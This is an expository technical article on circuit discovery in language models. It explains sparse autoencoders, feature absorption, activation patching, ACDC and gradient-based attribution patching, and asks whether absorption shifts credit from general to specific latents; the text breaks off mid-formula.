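# Circuit discovery in language models and whether feature absorption biases attribution toward child features

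## Circuits, sparse autoencoders, and parent and child features

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a neural network that produces a given behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's output by the computations inside it. A typical task is to find which components make a language model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Since 2024, researchers have built many circuits from the units of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal activity into units that people can often name. These units have a known defect called feature absorption, in which a unit for something specific (the word "short") activates in place of a unit for something general (words that start with S). If circuit discovery then gives the specific unit credit that belongs to the general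 feature, its account of the model is biased.

### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. These scores are the logits. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and then an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron", a plain feed-forward network). Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer $i$

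$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output. The running sum $r$ is the residual stream, and there is one for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it ("reads") and adds its result back in ("writes").

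The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which work independently. Each head moves information between positions, for instance from the token "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The MLP part works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits.

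The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can separate its terms and measure how much each contributed to the output. It represents information as directions, and its individual coordinates have no particular meaning. If you rotated the whole space and adjusted the matrices that read from and write to it to match, the model would behave identically.

### Circuits and the prompts that expose them

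The standard definition of a circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its computation (attention heads, neurons, embeddings) and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. For the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they found a circuit that accounts for most of the behaviour. It contains 26 attention heads and uses 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

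To say that a component matters for a behaviour, one needs a number for how strongly the model shows the behaviour. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. For GPT-2 small the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average, and the right name came out ahead in 99.3% of sentences. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this score partly because it also reveals components that push against the right answer. For spelling, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, the work that gave feature absorption its name, use a variant with 26 candidates. They give the model a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:" and compute

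$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

where $g[y]$ is the logit of the correct capital letter and the sum runs over the other 25.

Most methods also need a pair of prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is similar but has a different answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying one component's activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. An experiment can only find components that act differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal components that handle the two people, but not those that handle political leadership or the fact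 that the answer is a country.

The same caution applies to spelling. Replacing "short" with "dog" changes both the word and its first letter, so an effect on the output doesn't show which change caused it. Replacing "short" with "small" changes the word but keeps the first letter. Good pairs take work to construct, and Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, attribute circuit discovery's large confinement to a few standard tasks to this difficulty.

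### Why single neurons make poor units

Attention heads and whole MLP layers are coarse parts, each involved in many behaviours. Neurons are finer, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was rarely active, it represented more than two, using directions that overlapped a little and caused some interference between features. If large models do the same, each neuron takes part in several directions, and its activity has no single meaning.

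How much this hurts circuits in practice is less settled than it once was. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse autoencoder units, on the task of matching a verb to its subject in a 70-million-parameter model. Fewer than 100 nodes of the second kind accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. (The comparison flatters the autoencoders somewhat, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because their circuits also included large catch-all nodes for whatever the autoencoder missed.)

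Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reply that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, at the MLP layer's output, after the projection back down. Measuring them before that projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better scoring method as well, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly on the same kind of task. Compactness is therefore no longer a decisive reason to reject neurons, and Arora and colleagues list absorption among the reasons to prefer them. Much current circuit work still uses sparse autoencoders or their relatives, though, and there absorption could bias attribution.

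### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network with one very wide hidden layer that learns to copy its input. The input is an activation $x$ from the language model, say the residual stream at one token after one layer. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

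The first equation, the encoder, produces a list of numbers, usually far longer than $x$, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each entry $f_i$ is a latent, which "fires" when it is above zero. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds the activation. Each latent therefore has an encoder direction (a row of $W^{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction. The two directions need not match, and absorption involves a mismatch between them.

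Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, often the sum of the latents' activations. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents for each input. Neither term depends on what a latent means, so researchers have to look at the inputs that activate a latent after training to find out that it fires on, say, legal text or the word "short".

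The copy is never exact. Marks and colleagues therefore write the activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

with $v_i$ the decoder directions and $\varepsilon(x)$ the part that the SAE missed, which in their case held 1–15% of the variance. With the error kept in, the equation is an identity, and the latents can serve as nodes in a circuit without any change to what the model computes. A transcoder has a similar design but learns a different task: as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, it imitates an MLP layer, predicting the layer's output from its input.

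### Features are not latents

The literature uses "feature" for almost everything described in the last two sections. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four senses: single neurons, directions in activation space, dictionary elements (the latents of an SAE), and nodes in a circuit. It describes dictionary elements as the dominant sense. That usage is harmless except when someone asks whether the latents are right, because it makes that question impossible to state.

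Here a feature is a property that the model represents in its activations, whether or not any latent tracks it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) has a similar definition: a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and also matters causally to it. A latent is one hidden unit of an SAE or transcoder. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, put the first idea into a formula,

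$$x = \sum_j z_j\,a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ says how strongly it is present, and only a few $z_j$ differ from zero on any input. This looks just like the SAE's sum over latents, and the hope behind SAEs was that the two sums would match term by term. But a researcher can only ever inspect the second.

Leask and colleagues give reasons to doubt the match. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because it can then represent "blue square" with one active latent instead of two. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into pieces for scientists, Germany and famous people. Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. They prove that, under certain assumptions, large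 enough SAEs with suitable sparsity recover general and specific features together. In tests on two text-embedding models, recovery was best at the two largest SAE sizes for all three hierarchies they tried (prefixes, geography and species). If their result carries over to the models and SAEs that people use for circuits, larger SAEs may reduce part of the problem.

### Parents and children

In the feature hierarchy that Chanin and colleagues define, feature $f_1$ is the parent of feature $f_2$ if $f_2 \Rightarrow f_1$, meaning $f_1$ is present whenever $f_2$ is. In the running example, taken from their paper, "short" is a child of "starts with S" because a token that is the word "short" always starts with S. A token that starts with S isn't always "short", since it could be "snake".

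The example works only if models have a general letter feature and do not just store a spelling for each word. There is decent evidence that they do. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers on a model's activations, to name a word's first letter. They tested the probes on words absent from the training set, so memorising individual words could not help. In all 16 models, the probes beat a baseline given only information such as the word's length and which letters it contained.

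The evidence for the embedding alone is less clear. Acharya and colleagues find a bit over half of the first-letter signal already there. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested four models that spelled the first character correctly more than 94% of the time. In three of them, the character could also be recovered from the embedding with over 80% accuracy, but this took a nonlinear probe because a linear one failed. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and Acharya and colleagues make no causal claim.

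A parent or child latent is one that appears to track the parent or child feature, based on what it fires on. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S and another that fires on variants of "short". Only the second fires on the token "short" itself. The child feature still implies the parent feature, but the child latent can fire without the parent latent.

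Other work confirms that firing patterns are a poor guide to which latents are parents and which are children. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that no absorbing latent fires only where its parent latent fires, and concludes that such latents are not proper children. This is almost true by definition, since an absorbing latent fires where the parent latent does not. Conversely, *Tree SAE* (2026) shows that one latent can fire only when another does yet be unrelated to it in meaning. A latent is therefore called a child because of what it seems to track, regardless of where it fires relative to the parent latent.

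### Which one gets the credit

If a model uses a general letter feature on the prompt "short has the first letter:", its activation at "short" contains one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word. An SAE could reconstruct this activation with two latents, one for each direction. Under absorption, it instead uses a single "short" latent whose decoder direction contains both. The reconstruction is the same either way, so later layers receive the same vector.

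The circuit is different on this prompt. Its nodes are latents, and the "starts with S" latent is inactive, so the method attributes the letter direction's effect on the output to the "short" latent. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the model spells "short" through a kind of word-specific lookup, when in fact it uses a letter feature that "snake" and "sand" share. Erasing the general letter direction from the activation would test this. The spelling of "short" should be damaged along with the rest if the model relies on the shared feature, but should stay intact if the route is specific to the word.

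Chanin and colleagues warned in 2024 that absorption would make circuits of latents harder to work with, but their warning was not a measurement of bias. The attribution to the "short" latent can also be defended as arithmetically correct, because the latent writes the letter direction on this prompt and removing the latent removes the letter. On that view, the mistake comes later, when a person infers a mechanism from the label "short". A model with a general letter feature could also store the spelling of some common words individually. For those words, the word-specific circuit would be the true one, and a circuit drawn from latents could look the same whether the model stores the word's spelling or the latent has absorbed the general letter feature.

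## Finding circuits by ablation and patching

The most direct way to measure how much one part of a model contributes to an answer is to change that part while the model runs and see how the answer changes. Researchers found the first language-model circuits this way, and many of the faster methods that followed use gradients to estimate the effect of such a change.

### Swapping one activation

For the Mary and John task, activation patching works like this:

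1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and store every activation.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, say one attention head, with the value stored in step 2. The rest of the model computes as usual from there.
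4. Compare the new logit difference with the one from step 1.

With $m$ for the logit difference, $x$ for the clean prompt and $x'$ for the corrupted one, the effect of component $c$ is

$$\Delta_c = m\big(x \mid c \leftarrow c(x')\big) - m(x)$$

A large negative value means the head supplied something the model needed in order to prefer "Mary". A value near zero means either that the head did nothing relevant that differed between the two prompts or that another part of the model made up for the loss.

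The swap can also go the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes swapping from corrupted to clean as a test of whether the component is necessary, and swapping from clean to corrupted as a test of whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If two heads each carry the name, removing one does not change the answer, but restoring either one may bring the answer back.

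### What to put in its place

Patching is one form of ablation, but ablation can also use replacement values that don't come from a corrupted prompt. The simplest is zero, which assumes that a zero output represents the absence of information. That is doubtful for an attention head. Wang and colleagues point out that later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and they found that using zeros gave noisy results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing an irrelevant head can also push relevant later heads outside their normal range, so a circuit must keep more components to perform well.

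Sparse autoencoder latents are an exception, because most of them are already at zero on most inputs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, accepts zero as a principled choice for them. But under absorption, the "starts with S" latent is already at zero on the token "short", so setting it to zero changes nothing and its measured effect is zero.

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. It removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the result depends heavily on the set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over the original sentences, the repetition of one name would have been constant, and the ablation would have preserved it. Similarly, averaging over words that all start with S preserves the letter, so a general letter feature would look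 irrelevant. The average can also be a value that the model never produces. For example, Mueller describes two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, where no activations occur.

Resample ablation uses the activation from one other prompt, as in the steps above. The component really takes this value, but the value carries information from the other prompt, which can push the model towards a different answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a task where a model names an athlete's sport from three options. Mean-ablating the whole model removed the information it needed to answer, so it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When the activations were resampled from athletes in other sports, the model was right 0% of the time, because the new activations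 pointed to a wrong sport.

A more recent option is optimal ablation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes it as replacing a component's output with a constant vector, which starts at the component's mean and is adjusted by gradient descent to minimize the model's loss. This is meant to ensure that any remaining damage comes from missing information, not from an unusual replacement value.

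### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Patching a head changes the input of everything after it, so the measured effect combines the head's direct influence on the output with its influence through later heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two influences. It tests the connection from one head to a chosen receiver, which can be another head's input or the final logits.

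They first store activations from the clean and corrupted prompts. Then they run the clean prompt, replacing the sender's output with its output from the corrupted prompt and freezing every other head at its clean output. The MLPs recompute, so they count as part of the direct path. This run gives the input the receiver would get if only the sender had changed. Finally, they run the clean prompt again, insert that input at the receiver, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

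With this tool they worked backwards from the answer in GPT-2 small:

- They began with the logits as receiver. Patching heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply. These heads draw mainly on the position of the correct name and copy what they find. When Wang and colleagues fed names through them directly, the name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called them name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, write against the correct name.
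- Next they asked what steers the name movers, and made the receiver their queries, the vectors that determine which positions a head draws from. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. When Wang and colleagues patched all four, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The four heads mainly transmit where the repeated name stands, and to a lesser degree which name it is.
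- Those four heads in turn depend on heads that detect the repetition. Some draw on the first "John" from the second. Others are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what came after it.

If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, as Wang and colleagues propose, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. They intervened only on attention heads, although the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

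### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes weeks of judgement about where to look next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the pruning with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats GPT-2 small as a graph of about 32,000 edges, each carrying one component's output to a later component's input. Its score is the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities for the next token depart from the full model's. The user sets a threshold $\tau$, and the procedure is:

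1. Start with the whole graph $G$ as the candidate circuit $H$, and visit its nodes in order from output to input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, while all previously removed edges stay corrupted too. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Remove the edge for good if
$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$
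and otherwise put it back.
4. Continue until no nodes are left. The surviving edges are the circuit.

ACDC runs a forward pass for every candidate edge. A run on the Mary and John task took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU with a simplified graph, and runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. This was manageable for GPT-2 small but not for models a hundred times its size, which is one reason gradient estimates have largely replaced ACDC.

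On a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges. Earlier researchers had found all of these edges by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit. On the Mary and John task, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed, but missed the heads that push the output away from the correct answer. With a much lower threshold, it found those too, but it kept 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. Conmy and colleagues regard many of these as superfluous, but they also warn that the hand-made circuits are not a fully reliable standard for comparison.

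Mask learning replaces the edge-by-edge search with training. In the version of Subnetwork Probing that Conmy and colleagues adapted, each component gets a weight $z$ between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes

$$\tilde a = z\,a(x) + (1-z)\,a(x')$$

Gradient descent adjusts all the mask weights together, using a loss with one term that keeps the output close to the full model's and another that favours small masks. The method then rounds each weight to 0 or 1. Later methods mask edges, and one of them, IBCircuit, described by Seth and colleagues, needs no corrupted prompts. But researchers must train a mask from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tried to avoid this by training a single pruning policy with reinforcement learning on twelve behaviours. After brief extra training on each of seven new behaviours, the policy found circuits of 290 to 700 edges in GPT-2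 small, but it did not match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or computation.

### Faithfulness and how it depends on the ablation

All these methods need a way to judge the result. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and asks how much of the behaviour survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common form of the score,

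$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, $m(G)$ that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the empty-circuit baseline. Their circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, which makes it 87% faithful.

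That 87% is specific to mean ablation of whole heads at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual edges, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues had hypothesised, the median score rose well above 100%, so by this measure the circuit outperformed the model it was meant to explain. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit fails on many prompts.

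The choice of replacement activations also affects circuit discovery. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on five tasks with known or hand-made circuits, once with activations from corrupted prompts and once with zeros. They scored how well ACDC separated the circuit's edges from the rest, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance.

| Task | Corrupted-prompt activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.869 | 0.539 |
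| Later year | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Compiled program: share of x's | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Compiled program: reverse a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |

Zeroing activations did worse on the three language tasks but perfectly on the last two. The last two tasks use tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiler, so the true algorithm is known exactly. Miller and colleagues explain the reversal for the program that counts x's. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt (resampling) leaves the positions intact, so the edge looks unnecessary, whereas zeroing destroys them. Conmy and colleagues scored against the edges that matter under zeroing. When Miller and colleagues scored the same task against the edges that matter under resampling, ACDC and two competing methods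 recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a circuit only in combination with a choice of ablation. For example, the Mary and John circuit includes the machinery for deciding that a name should come next under zero ablation, but not under mean ablation over sentences with other names. Similarly, a claim that a method gives too much credit to a "short" latent needs to specify the comparison, because the right amount of credit depends on it.

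### When a backup takes over

Wang and colleagues ran into a different problem when they knocked out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, some of which had contributed little before, started copying the name. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspect the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network.

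Mueller connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Patching relies on the counterfactual account, in which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it. Philosophers call this preemption, and backup heads are a case of it. Ablating components one at a time misses the backup, because its effect shows up only after the main component is removed.

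If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, neither throw passes the counterfactual test, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway. This is called overdetermination. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC found only one of them, because it removed the first head it tried and the output then depended on the second. A gradient-based score found neither. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, so it is unclear how often it distorts real circuits.

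One partial remedy is to ablate the components already found and search again. Another is to test sets of components together, though the number of possible sets grows exponentially. Mueller also recommends injecting a high activation where a component is inactive, to see whether that produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left them up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, most of the original 3.56. A circuit can therefore be faithful and still omit much of what the model can use when other components are removed.

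If a model has both a general letter feature and a stored spelling for "short", removing either one could leave the answer intact. A search that tests components one at a time might then give both almost no credit, or give all the credit to whichever it tested last.

### Mixed inputs and interchangeable circuits

Most studies run discovery on one dataset per task and present the result as the model's mechanism for that task. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset involves more than one mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one circuit for addition and another for entity binding (reading that the key is in box D, then saying what box D contains), each made up of the top 5% of edges. The addition circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. They then ran discovery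 on an equal mixture of both datasets and got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% occurred in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. The single circuit therefore combined two mechanisms, which could not be inferred from its faithfulness scores.

The same can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They tested 136 pairs of variants by running each variant's circuit on the other variant's prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Those 7 are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, since a one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other. As a remedy, they propose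 grouping prompts by their attribution patterns before circuit discovery. This separated the variants in all 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, but in the other pairs it was not consistently better than splitting the data at random.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found the converse, circuits that look different but do the same thing. In their copying task, the model is given A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control. They ran ACDC three times per condition in five Pythia models, of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but even repeated runs on the same band returned different edges. Edges specific to one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters,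 a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did find separate mechanisms.

They also found that a lenient evaluation hides much of this. Accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher if the test keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component rather than only the edges ACDC chose.

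In both studies, comparing edges was a weak guide to whether mechanisms differ. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Running a circuit on the other inputs is a better test, but absorbed latents could make its results misleading. A circuit found on "snake" would include the "starts with S" latent, which does not activate on "short", and omit the "short" latent, which encodes the first letter of that word. The circuit would therefore fail on "short" even if the model uses the same letter feature to spell both words. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test for feature-level differences within components, so their result does not show how common such false failures are.

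## Estimating ablation effects with gradients

Exact patching is slow because it takes a separate forward pass for every component or edge. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda proposed using the model's gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once. This method is now standard in circuit discovery, including for circuits made of latents.

### Gradient times activation change

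Take a component whose activation is $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one, and let $\delta = a' - a$. Write $M(a)$ for the logit difference as a function of this one activation, with the prompt fixed and all later layers recomputed. Exact patching measures

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

Close to $a$, the function $M$ is nearly a straight line, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives

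$$M(a+\delta) \approx M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta, \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation changes, and $\delta$ is how far patching would move the activation. Their product $\hat\Delta$ is the attribution patching score.

Scoring every component in the model takes three passes. A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component. One backward pass from the logit difference gives every gradient, because backpropagation computes the gradient at each intermediate activation on its way to the input. Each score then takes one dot product, whether the model has 144 heads or a million latents.

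The gradient describes the effect of changing one component while nothing else is patched. The score therefore estimates the effect of ablating components one at a time and has the same limitations as that method, such as missing backup heads.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the idea to edges. A component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so corrupting the edge from sender $u$ to receiver $v$ shifts the input of $v$ by exactly $z'_u - z_u$, the change in the sender's output. The score for edge attribution patching (EAP) is

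$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v M$$

where $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. One difference per sender and one gradient per receiver cover every pair. The circuit consists of the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with hand-made circuits, and EAP recovered the circuit better on two of them.

It did so with rough estimates. On the Python documentation task, estimated and exact effects correlated only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about double the exact values. To see why, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the worst-estimated edges from clean to corrupted values. The logit difference rose steeply and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that survive.

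Underestimates are more dangerous for discovery than overestimates because they hide a component altogether. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, found two sources of them. The first is saturated attention. If a head already puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change to its query has almost no effect, though a large change might. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly. The second is cancellation, where large positive and negative effects sum to almost nothing. They address this by randomly dropping parts of the backward pass.

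### Averaging the gradient along a path

Saturation can make the gradient estimate badly wrong, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the logit difference is the output of a later neuron that computes $\tanh(a)$ from the activation $a$, where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 for large $a$. Let $a = 4$ on the clean prompt and $0$ on the corrupted one, so $\delta = -4$.

- The exact effect of patching is $\tanh(0) - \tanh(4) = -0.999$.
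- The gradient at $a = 4$ is $1 - \tanh^2(4) = 0.0013$, so attribution patching gives $0.0013 \times (-4) = -0.005$.

The component is responsible for the entire logit difference, and its score is half a percent of what it should be.

Integrated gradients, an older method for scoring input features, avoids this by averaging the gradient over points on the straight line between the two activations. At $0.8$, $1.6$, $2.4$, $3.2$ and $4$, the gradients are $0.559$, $0.151$, $0.032$, $0.007$ and $0.001$. Their average is $0.150$, which gives an estimate of $-0.60$. The estimate is $-0.80$ with ten points and $-0.96$ with fifty. As the number of points grows, it converges to the exact effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

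Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, scores an edge as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\nabla_v M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{S}(e - e')\right)$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $M$ is now a function of those embeddings. The model runs on $S$ blends of the two prompts, and each run supplies gradients for all edges. Five blends were enough in practice, so the cost is about five times that of EAP. Blending also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the score. Plain EAP can't, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been patched, and its gradient there is zero.

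The average converged on the exact effect in the $\tanh$ example because only one activation moved. EAP-IG moves the whole input, so all the activations change together and an edge's score also includes interactions with other components. The score therefore may not converge on the effect of patching that edge alone.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact effects and ranked the most important edges more accurately, although its errors were not consistently smaller. As a result, its circuits were equally or more faithful on all six tasks. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. On the Mary and John task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they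 used the logit difference, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error itself. Taking the Taylor expansion one term further splits it in two:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$. The first term measures how much $M$ curves in the direction of the patch, and $\Phi$ is the remainder. If the Hessian changes along the path at a rate of at most $L_3$, then $|\Phi(\delta)| \le L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, so the remainder is small for small patches but can grow quickly for larger ones. When Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from three points on each path, the bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma 2 2B.

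The bending comes mostly from the network downstream of a component, not from the component's own nonlinearity, such as a neuron's activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the full downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A correction based on local curvature left errors above 750%, much worse than no correction. In the $\tanh$ example, too, the bend comes from the later neuron, so inspecting the component that supplies $a$ would not reveal it.

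This leads to a warning sign that does not require exact patching. The reliability score

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

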